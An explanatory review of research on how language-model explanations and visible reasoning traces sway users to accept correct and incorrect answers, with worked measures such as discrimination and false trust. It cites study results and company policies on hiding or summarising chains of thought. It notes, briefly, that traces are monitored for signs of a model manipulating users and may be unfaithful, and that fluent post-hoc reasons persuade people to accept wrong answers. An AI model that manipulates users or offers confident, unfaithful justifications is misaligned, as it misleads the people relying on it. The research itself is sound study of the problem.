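# How language model explanations and visible reasoning affect whether users accept answers

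## What is shown to users, and how is its effect measured?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually gives reasons with its answer, and many products also show some of the text the model generated before answering. Suppose someone asks whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles, and the model wrongly answers that it is east, because Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast while Reno is in Nevada, which borders California on the east. Reno is actually west of Los Angeles, at almost 120 degrees west compared with about 118, because the Californian coast slants to the south-east. But each of the model's reasons is true, and a reader without a map could easily accept the answer.

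The reasons may have persuaded that reader to accept an answer they would otherwise have looked up. They may also have exposed the mistake, since a careful reader can see that the relative position of two states doesn't establish the relative position of two cities. Researchers try to separate these effects by showing the same answers to different groups, varying the text around the answers, and recording who accepts them. The results depend a good deal on which text they show and what they measure.

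### The kinds of display

A *rationale* is any text that a model gives to support its answer, whenever and however the model produced it. Experimenters use an answer-only display, which has no rationale, as their baseline.

A *post-hoc explanation* is a rationale that a model writes to justify an answer that is already fixed. The reasons about Reno are an example. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so once "east" was in the reply, the model wrote the sentences that followed to support it. The explanation can also come from a different model than the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, took DeepSeek R1's answers to Indian engineering-entrance problems and had DeepSeek V3 write justifications for them.

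A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. The model uses it to try approaches, check results and drop lines of reasoning that fail. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Because the trace comes first and the model draws on it, it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may not be one. A rationale is *faithful* if it accurately reports what led the model to its answer. A faithful rationale can still be mistaken. If the model did reason from coast to state to verdict, its rationale about Reno is faithful, even though the verdict is wrong because Reno is in the west.

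A *trace summary* is a shortened, rewritten version of the trace that a product shows instead of the original. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model answers a question about the capital of France in six words. The summary of its reasoning is more than seventy words long and includes the idea that, because Paris is known for its art and culture, it "might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", although the answer contains no such hint. Summaries like this one are easy to read, but readers cannot tell what was left out.

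It can be unclear whether users are seeing a reasoning trace or a post-hoc explanation. For an experiment in *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) needed full reasoning traces. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, because they said it exposes its complete reasoning. Palod and colleagues describe the readable text from the same model family as commentary, distinct from the real intermediate tokens and possibly written afterwards. If they are right, the traces used in the experiment may have been post-hoc explanations.

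Layout matters too. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish a reasoning trace from its representation, the form in which a user sees it. The same solution can appear as a plain chain of steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a list of smaller problems. A less common format, the *two-sided explanation*, gives arguments both for and against an answer or claim. Any display with enough text can contain an *inconsistency*, two statements in the model's output that cannot both be true. If the reply about Reno had also mentioned the two longitudes, it would have contradicted its own first line, and the reader could have noticed the contradiction.

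### What current products show

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning trace from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives monitoring as the first reason. The company wanted to be able to read the trace for signs of, for example, an attempt to manipulate the user. This meant it could not train the trace to comply with policy or to please anyone, and it did not want to show users such untrained text directly. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and tried to partly make up for them by providing a model-written summary and training the model to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

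The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, gives access to the raw trace of its R1 model, which is why Palod and colleagues could use it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes DeepSeek's API (the interface through which other software calls the model) as returning the chain of thought verbatim. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025), pressure from DeepSeek and other rivals led OpenAI to show ChatGPT users more of the steps that its o3-mini model took. OpenAI said the change would "make it easier for people to understand how the model thinks".

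Anthropic first showed users the raw trace and then withdrew it. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), published when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, listed three benefits of showing the trace: users could more easily understand and check answers, researchers could look for contradictions between a model's reasoning and its output, and many people found the text interesting. It also listed drawbacks. The traces were impersonal in tone and contained some half-baked or misleading passages. Anthropic could not guarantee that they were faithful, and its results at the time suggested that they often left out factors behind a decision. Malicious users might also study them to find ways around the model's safeguards. By June 2025, with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* told developers that the API now returned a summary to prevent misuse.

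That policy has since become stricter. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace, and a different model from the one that answers writes the summary. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, developers get an empty field unless they request the summary. Anthropic's stated reason for omitting the text is that the answer starts to appear sooner. On several models, requests to include the internal reasoning in the reply itself may be refused.

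OpenAI likewise withholds the raw text from developers and supplies a summary only on request. It also removes stored reasoning from a conversation when a developer switches to another family of models, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation (training one model on the output of another). OpenAI does not say it hides the text to prevent distillation, though that motive would be consistent with the "competitive advantage" it cited in 2024.

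Google also returns only the answer by default, as its *Gemini thinking* explains, but developers can turn on thought summaries. Google recommends reading these when a response disappoints, to see how the model reached its conclusion and steer it towards a better one. Some developers wanted more than summaries, and in 2025 they complained in the forum thread *Massive Regression* after detailed traces disappeared from Google's AI Studio. A reply from Google's side acknowledged that raw thoughts had clear value and that some uses required them.

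These settings concern what a company gives developers, but what an ordinary user sees depends on the product built with it. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down that users may not open. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, protested in the forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* that the tool no longer showed the summaries, although the API still returned them. According to the Google reply in *Massive Regression*, a very small share of people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, which the reply used as an argument for showing summaries.

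Experiment participants who are shown a trace and asked a question about it will probably read at least some of it. A ChatGPT user who never opens the drop-down containing the reasoning sees only the answer and any post-hoc explanation in the reply. Laboratory results therefore apply to people who look at the reasoning, who may be a minority of the users offered it in a product.

The companies' case for visible reasoning also rests on predictions about users. Anthropic expected visibility to make answers easier to check, and Google expects its summaries to help people correct the model. Reading the trace can't settle whether these predictions are right. Testing them requires counting the answers people accept when the model is right and when it is wrong.

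### Counting what people accept

*Acceptance* means that the user adopts the model's answer or judges it correct. The share of correct answers that users accept is $a$, and the share of wrong answers that they accept is $b$. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, so $b$ measures it. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so it requires a high $a$ and a low $b$. *Discrimination* is the difference $a - b$. It is zero when a user's decisions are unrelated to whether the answers are correct, as when the user accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin.

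Two further measures depend on the model as well as on the user. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. The user judges rightly by accepting a correct answer, which happens in a share $p \cdot a$ of all cases, or by rejecting a wrong one, which happens in a share $(1-p)(1-b)$. So

$$\text{user accuracy} = p \cdot a + (1-p)(1-b).$$

*False trust* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod and colleagues define it as the probability that an answer is incorrect given that the user deemed it correct, which comes to

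$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)\,b}{p \cdot a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. When users see only the answer, they accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Adding an explanation makes them more willing to accept answers in general, so both rates rise by ten percentage points.

| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
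| Acceptance of correct answers, $a$ | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers, $b$ | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Discrimination, $a - b$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| User accuracy when $p = 0.5$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False trust when $p = 0.5$ | 0.400 | 0.417 |
| User accuracy when $p = 0.9$ | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| False trust when $p = 0.9$ | 0.069 | 0.074 |

An explanation can raise user accuracy without making users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, users might accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without an explanation, and 70% and 50% with one. If the model gets 50 of 100 questions right, users make 60 correct judgements without the explanation (30 acceptances and 30 rejections) and 60 with it (35 and 25). If the model gets 90 right, they make 60 correct judgements without the explanation (54 and 6) and 68 with it (63 and 5). User accuracy rises by eight points in the second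 case, even though users accept five of the ten wrong answers instead of four.

In general, if an explanation raises the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers by the same amount $d$, user accuracy changes by $d(2p - 1)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. User accuracy rises if $p$ is above 0.5, falls if it is below, and stays the same at 0.5. Persuasion can therefore raise average accuracy without helping anyone spot an error, because the model is usually right and users had been rejecting too many of its correct answers. That gain may be all that matters to someone who wants the most correct answers, but it is a poor guide to safety when errors are rare but serious.

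When the model is accurate, user accuracy can rise even if a display makes people less discerning. At $p = 0.9$, suppose an explanation raised $a$, the acceptance rate for correct answers, from 0.60 to 0.62 and $b$, the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 0.40 to 0.55. User accuracy would rise from 0.600 to 0.603, while discrimination ($a - b$) would fall from 0.20 to 0.07. Accepting every answer would give a user accuracy of 0.90. A user who rejected every wrong answer would have to accept at least 89% of the correct ones to match that.

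False trust depends on $p$ and on the ratio of $a$ to $b$, which is why it rose slightly in the example although the difference between the two rates did not change. Palod and colleagues point out that a user who judges every answer wrong has the lowest false trust, although rejecting every answer is not useful. (Strictly, the formula is undefined in this case because it divides zero by zero.) They therefore also report the two acceptance rates, calling $a$ "correct judgment" and $b$ "misjudgment".

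They also fixed the model's accuracy by hand. Each participant saw eight problems, four with a correct answer and four with a wrong one, because with a nearly perfect model people who accept everything are right most of the time and every display looks good. The choice is sensible, but it makes false trust in the laboratory different from false trust in daily use. People who accept 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones have a false trust of 40% when half the answers are wrong, and of about 7% when a tenth are. The rates $a$ and $b$ carry over better to daily use, as long as people do not change their habits when they learn how often the model errs, which they may well do.

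### Trust ratings and behaviour

Many studies also ask people how much they trust the system or how helpful they found its explanation. These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter to companies that want people to come back. But they measure attitudes towards the system, which can improve whether or not people get better at rejecting its errors.

The invented explanation described earlier raises $a$, the acceptance rate for correct answers, from 0.60 to 0.70, and $b$, the rate for wrong answers, from 0.40 to 0.50. A better explanation would raise $a$ to 0.80 and leave $b$ at 0.40. When half the model's answers are correct, users accept 60% of all answers with either explanation, up from 50% without one. They might well give the same trust rating in both cases, since they agree with the model more often either way. But user accuracy is 0.60 with the first explanation and 0.70 with the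 second. Trust ratings and overall acceptance therefore can't distinguish the two explanations. The experimenter has to measure $a$ and $b$ separately, which requires knowing which answers are wrong and including enough of them.

Studies measure behaviour in several ways. Palod and colleagues had people judge whether the model's answer was correct, and paid them 25 cents for each right judgement as an incentive to look. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but would mostly be unable to solve the problems unaided. This makes the effect of the text easier to see, but the results apply less to experts who can check the answer themselves. Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems with the model's help and scored their answers, so the scores reflect both the display's effect and the participants' own skill. Lim and colleagues planted single errors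 in otherwise correct traces and asked people to find the faulty step. The three tasks require different abilities, so a display could help with one and hinder another. Someone can solve a problem without deciding whether the model was right, and can find a faulty step without knowing whether it makes the answer wrong.

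## Do written explanations make people accept wrong answers?

In most experiments, written explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. They also make people more likely to accept right ones, so whether an explanation helps overall depends on how often the model is right and how people would have judged the answers without it.

Before chatbots were common, researchers had already found that explanations can make people accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with a model's recommendations. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence in it. Several teams have since tested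 whether this result holds for the paragraphs of reasons that language models now attach to almost any answer.

### Fact-checking with ChatGPT

An early test used GPT-3.5, which ran ChatGPT in 2023 and is much weaker than today's models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) paid 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a collection of claims that contributors wrote from Wikipedia and meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit.

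Sixteen people saw only the claims. Another sixteen also saw ten paragraphs per claim that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third group of sixteen saw each claim with a short explanation from ChatGPT, which included its verdict. Of the remaining two groups, one saw arguments for both verdicts and the other saw the paragraphs and the explanation together. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

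People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages, but people with explanations took 1.01 minutes per claim and people with passages took 2.53. On these averages the explanation looks like the better tool, since it gave the same accuracy in less than half the time. The averages hide a large difference between the claims that ChatGPT got right and the claims it got wrong:

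| Correct judgements | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and explanation | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation judged claims less accurately than people who saw only the claim, and less accurately than chance. They accepted 87% of its correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 percentage points. People who read passages instead never saw ChatGPT's verdict, but their judgements matched it on 79% of the claims it got right and 46% of those it got wrong, a gap of 33 points. Average accuracy was similar with explanations and with passages only because ChatGPT was usually right.

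Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When asked how they had decided, they most often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Participants who rejected a correct explanation had mostly relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One of them accepted a false claim about a music room in Alcatraz because they had once toured the prison and thought they remembered the room.

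The groups were small, and each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations on average. Si and colleagues call the fall from 49% to 35% significant, but based on their means and standard deviations it is about 1.7 standard errors, which is borderline. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is about 2.2 standard errors. Comparing the table's rows is also safer than comparing its columns, because the claims that ChatGPT got wrong were harder for everyone. Sometimes the search had missed evidence that both ChatGPT and the passages group needed. ChatGPT was right 80% of the time when the ten paragraphs contained all the evidence and 68% of the time when they did not.

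### How accurate the model has to be

The split figures make it possible to work out how often a model must be right before its explanations are worth having. With $p$ again as the model's accuracy, people with explanations are right in a share $0.87p + 0.35(1-p)$ of cases, and people with only the claim in a share $0.61p + 0.49(1-p)$. Explanations are better when

$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.61p + 0.49(1-p),$$

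which simplifies to $0.40p > 0.14$, or $p > 0.35$. An explanation gains 26 points when the model is right and loses 14 when it is wrong, so the model can be wrong more often than not and still help on average.

The model has to be more accurate for explanations to help more than passages do. Compared with passages, explanations raise people's accuracy by only 8 points when the model is right and lower it by 19 when it is wrong. The condition becomes $0.27p > 0.19$, so the model has to be right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, only slightly above that threshold, which is why the two groups were almost equally accurate. By the same formula, if a model were right 95% of the time, people with explanations would reach 84% accuracy, compared with 78% for people with passages.

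The calculation assumes that the rates in the table stay the same when the model improves, but they might not. People may check a model less once they learn that it is rarely wrong. A stronger model will make its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where its reasons may be more difficult to fault. It would also get different claims wrong, and on those, people with passages might score above or below the 54% they got on ChatGPT's mistakes.

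The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious and ignores time saved. A reader with a hundred claims to check in one afternoon might reasonably prefer explanations from a model that was right 65% of the time, while a newspaper that would have to print a correction might prefer passages even if the model was right 80% of the time. The 8-point gain is also uncertain with groups of sixteen. Changing it by up to one standard error in either direction puts the break-even point between about 59% and 86%.

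The experiment also lacked an answer-only group. People saw either ChatGPT's verdict with its reasons or no verdict. Some of the overreliance may therefore have come from the verdict itself rather than the reasons. To measure the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to compare responses to the same answer with and without them.

### What reasons add to a bare answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran that comparison with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether the response included an explanation, and whether it included links to sources. Every participant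 saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants did not know this and never learned whether an answer had been correct.

GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong explanations when given an answer and asked why it was correct. The explanations were therefore post hoc, although Kim and colleagues note that they resembled what the model wrote when given only the question.

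The questions were deliberately hard. The team wrote 32 of them from two National Geographic Kids books of strange facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of those people answered correctly. With two possible answers, a score below half means that most people's first guess was wrong. In the conditions without source links, the results were:

| | Right answer, no explanation | Right answer, explanation | Wrong answer, no explanation | Wrong answer, explanation |
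|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta | 67.2% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Rated quality of justification (1 to 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 2.81 | 5.51 |
| Wrote a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Kim and colleagues report that explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers (11.0 points) than for wrong ones (4.6 points). Without explanations, participants were correct 67.2% of the time when Theta was right and 21.8% when it was wrong, for a mean of 44.5%. With explanations, the two figures were 78.2% and 17.2%, for a mean of 47.7%. Participants' overall accuracy therefore rose slightly, even though they accepted more wrong answers. It stayed below the 50% expected from guessing because the questions were chosen to mislead.

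That choice also explains why people without explanations agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The wrong answer was usually the one they would have guessed. People had to go against their intuition to accept a right answer, and some reasons helped them do so. Reasons had less room to raise acceptance of wrong answers, since 78% of participants accepted those without any explanation. The pattern could well be reversed on questions where people's first guess is usually right.

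Neither the small gain in accuracy nor the small rise in overreliance is well established by itself. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between how much explanations affect agreement with right answers and with wrong ones. If the two effects are equal, explanations would not change accuracy when the model is right half the time. The 4.6-point rise in overreliance is about 1.4 standard errors if the responses are treated as independent. The rise is more convincing when the conditions with source links are included, since agreement with wrong answers then went from about 73% to 80% overall. Three of the twelve wrong explanations also contradicted themselves, which held agreement down.

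The effect on people's opinion of the answers was much larger. Participants rated the quality of explanations almost the same for right and wrong answers, at 5.52 and 5.51. About two thirds wrote a follow-up question after a wrong answer without an explanation, but fewer than three in ten did when the wrong answer came with one.

It is hard to say how many mistakes those missing questions would have caught, because participants never saw replies to them. There is some evidence from a preliminary study by the same team, in which 16 people answered questions in live conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. They then went through the same questions again and were encouraged to challenge ChatGPT or ask for more. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right.

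### Judging photographs of skin

A medical experiment found a larger harmful effect. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 people without medical training photographs of skin and asked whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (a harmless mole). Each participant saw twelve photographs, of which an image classifier had classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Participants judged every photograph both with and without the classifier's help.

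Some participants saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence in it. Others also saw a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. A third group got a heat map of the relevant parts of the photograph, and a fourth got similar photographs with the same diagnosis. As in Palod and colleagues' experiment with entrance problems, the reasons came from a different model than the answer did.

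Correct predictions raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points without written reasons and 13.4 points with them, while wrong predictions lowered it by 14.6 and 21.1 points. The effects of the heat maps and similar photographs fell between these figures for both correct and wrong predictions. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the mistake by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a reader without training had little reason to doubt that it was conclusive.

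The quality of the text seems to have mattered little. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. Even among poorly rated explanations, people with text did 11.7 points better than people with heat maps when the prediction was right. This suggests that good reasons weren't why they accepted the prediction.

People given written reasons still improved most overall because the classifier was right five times out of six. Their accuracy rose by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 with the prediction alone, but the differences between displays were not significant. Most of the improvement from the classifier's help came from harmless moles that people would otherwise have mistaken for cancer. An accuracy score counts such a false alarm the same as a missed melanoma, even though a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

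The break-even calculation can be repeated for each comparison:

| Study | Explanation compared with | Change when model is right | Change when model is wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | no help | +26 points | −14 points | 35% |
| Si and colleagues | passages | +8 | −19 | 70% |
| Kim and colleagues | bare answer | +11.0 | −4.6 | 29% |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | bare prediction | +4.8 | −6.5 | 58% |

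Much of the difference between the two bottom rows probably comes from what people knew beforehand. A wrong explanation can only lower someone's score on questions they would otherwise have got right. In the trivia experiment, just 22% of participants rejected a wrong answer given without an explanation, so adding one could not lower that share by much. In the skin experiment, people judged about 70% of the photographs correctly without any help.

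### Doctors

The same arithmetic weakens the most reassuring result in the dermatology study. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of twelve photographs. The model's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations, and the researchers concluded that the physicians were resilient to these errors.

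But the task was very difficult, and without help the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Copying a wrong diagnosis from the model doesn't lower accuracy when the physician would have been wrong anyway, so accuracy could fall by only about 11 points even if every physician followed every mistake. Measuring overreliance here would require counting how often physicians typed the model's wrong diagnosis.

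The researchers tried to account for the task's difficulty by also giving it to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the model was right, and found more deferential participants among the students. This measure has a similar weakness, because it also counts people who ignored the model and didn't know the answer. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions on average. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would get all of those wrong about three times in four, even without looking at the model's advice.

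The comparison with students suggests that training helps, since both groups saw the same photographs. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, describes the effect as fading "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training, which is more cautious than calling physicians resilient. Written reasons did not make physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. The accuracy of their first diagnosis rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that could be chance. The reasons did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) takes as a sign that explanations can help people who know enough to assess them.

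A trial with radiologists tested this more directly by counting how often they followed wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists twenty real cases each, with a short history and at least one scan per case. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers call the last format a chain of thought, but it was not a reasoning trace. GPT-4 wrote it for the reader on request, and in the example they print, the diagnosis comes before the reasons.

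Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't show this advantage over the short output. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% with the short output.

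Part of the improvement came from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to explain step by step (80% of cases) than when asked only for a diagnosis (75%). Step-by-step explanations kept their advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the output was correct. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, participants' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the short output, and the difference was no longer significant. The researchers point out that this excludes the cases where the model's help mattered most.

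The list of five diagnoses had a much worse effect. Radiologists followed its top suggestion in 80% of cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. But the formats were wrong on different sets of cases. The list's top suggestion was wrong in seven of the twenty cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in four, so some of the list's extra errors may have been more plausible to radiologists.

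The trial is still the best evidence that giving reasons doesn't always increase overreliance. The radiologists could check each step against a scan they knew how to read, unlike the lay people with their photographs. The "short output" also contained some reasons, often three brief paragraphs, so the experiment mostly compared a longer rationale with a shorter one.

### Screening applications for funding

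Many professional decisions have no agreed right answer and nothing like a scan to check. MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, has to reject about half of its applications before outside judges see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 real applications to a competition on health equity. The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and its reasons. A countdown gave them two and a half minutes per application.

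The screeners applied five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the applicant had built a prototype. The staff regarded the other two as matters of judgement, such as whether the application was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

Seeing GPT-4's reasons made a difference only when it recommended rejecting an application on a matter of judgement. Unaided screeners would have rejected 24% of these applications. Screeners who saw only the recommendation rejected 44%, and those who also saw the reasons rejected 56%. Experts and students responded to these recommendations in much the same way. When GPT-4 recommended passing an application, screeners passed it 88% of the time with or without reasons. When it recommended rejection on a factual criterion, they agreed about 80% of the time in both cases.

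GPT-4's rejections also depended partly on the pass mark the researchers chose. The model scored each application on each criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75% because the organisers wanted to eliminate more than half of the entries. The researchers describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. An application could therefore fail because of where they set the pass mark, and still come with a paragraph explaining why it deserved to fail.

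Some evidence suggests that reasons help people who examine them. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application on a factual criterion and gave its reasons, screeners were more likely to overrule it if they clicked around the application more. But screeners chose how much to click, and those who clicked more may have done so because they already disagreed.

Lane and colleagues used quality ratings from outside judges to check whether the rejected applications deserved rejection. Screeners who saw only GPT-4's recommendations selected better applications than either unaided screeners or screeners who also saw reasons. The team's later versions disagree about whether recommendations with reasons improved on unaided screening. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report that both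 kinds of AI help did. A newer version, quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. It adds that reasons led screeners to reject more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In all three versions, screeners who saw reasons complied with GPT-4 more often than those who saw the recommendation alone, but made no better choices.

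## Why does a fluent explanation persuade?

Written reasons swayed lay people in the skin experiment even when dermatologists rated those reasons poorly, so something other than their quality must have helped persuade people. Researchers have proposed several causes. Readers may take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is well supported, or assume that text is true because it is easy to read. They may be persuaded by seeing that there is a reason, whatever it says. They may also not check the explanation because checking takes too much work for what they would gain.

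These accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, because a chatbot's paragraph is usually long, easy to read, full of reasons and tedious to check. But they lead to different predictions. If length persuades, padding should raise acceptance. If ease of reading persuades, wording the same content more clumsily should lower acceptance. If the mere presence of a reason persuades, an empty reason should work as well as a real one. If people are avoiding the work of checking, overreliance should fall when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

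### Longer explanations

The best-known evidence on explanation length comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compares a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The model's confidence was the output probability it assigned to its answer. Human confidence was a participant's estimate of the chance that the answer was right, based on the model's explanation. Across two experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions.

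In the first experiment, participants read the models' default explanations. The table gives two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
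|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but people who read the explanations did little better than guess. The calibration figures make people's judgment look worse than it was, because Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. Even so, people's calibration error on the trivia questions was only slightly larger than the model's.

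In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models for explanations at three lengths, each in versions that described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The shortest explanations gave only the answer and that statement of confidence, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still with long ones. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a difference than no difference, were over 100 and 25 respectively. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statement, and the Bayes factor mildly favoured no difference.

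Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers relied on shallow cues such as length. That may be right, but the long explanations also contained more reasons. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the long "not sure" explanation included a doubt about the correct answer, followed by reasons to accept it after all. The short one included a doubt and ended with a different option. A reader would have had good reason to trust the long version more, regardless of its length. Still, people do seem to value detail for its own sake. A participant in Kim and colleagues' preliminary study said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

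*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) tested the effect of length more cleanly. Its randomised trial used ten reviews of conference papers, each in its original form and in a "uselessly elongated" version that made the same points. According to Steyvers and colleagues' summary, readers found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative. This is good evidence that padding impresses people, but the raters were judging the quality of a review, not deciding whether to accept an answer.

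Length seemed to matter less in two 2026 experiments with language model text. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people chose between a more and a less sustainable option, each with its own explanation. Having the longer explanation did not significantly raise an option's chances of being chosen (odds ratio 1.24, 95% interval 0.84 to 1.84). The way the explanation presented the option mattered more. The explanations were short, averaging around 30 words in some conditions, so the result may not apply to a chatbot's longer paragraphs.

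Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found no consistent effect of explanation length. They asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking problems. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of wrong answers with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. The researchers suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the design cannot support this. They sorted the explanations into thirds by word count after GPT-5 had written them, so each length group covered different problems. Only seven answers were wrong, which leaves two or three per group, and one easy problem could have produced the higher rate for medium explanations. The researchers also planted the errors in the conclusions and left the reasoning intact, so participants could catch a mistake by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow.

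Longer explanations from a language model raise users' confidence, but it is still unclear how much of this increase comes from the length and how much from the extra reasons.

### Text that is easy to read

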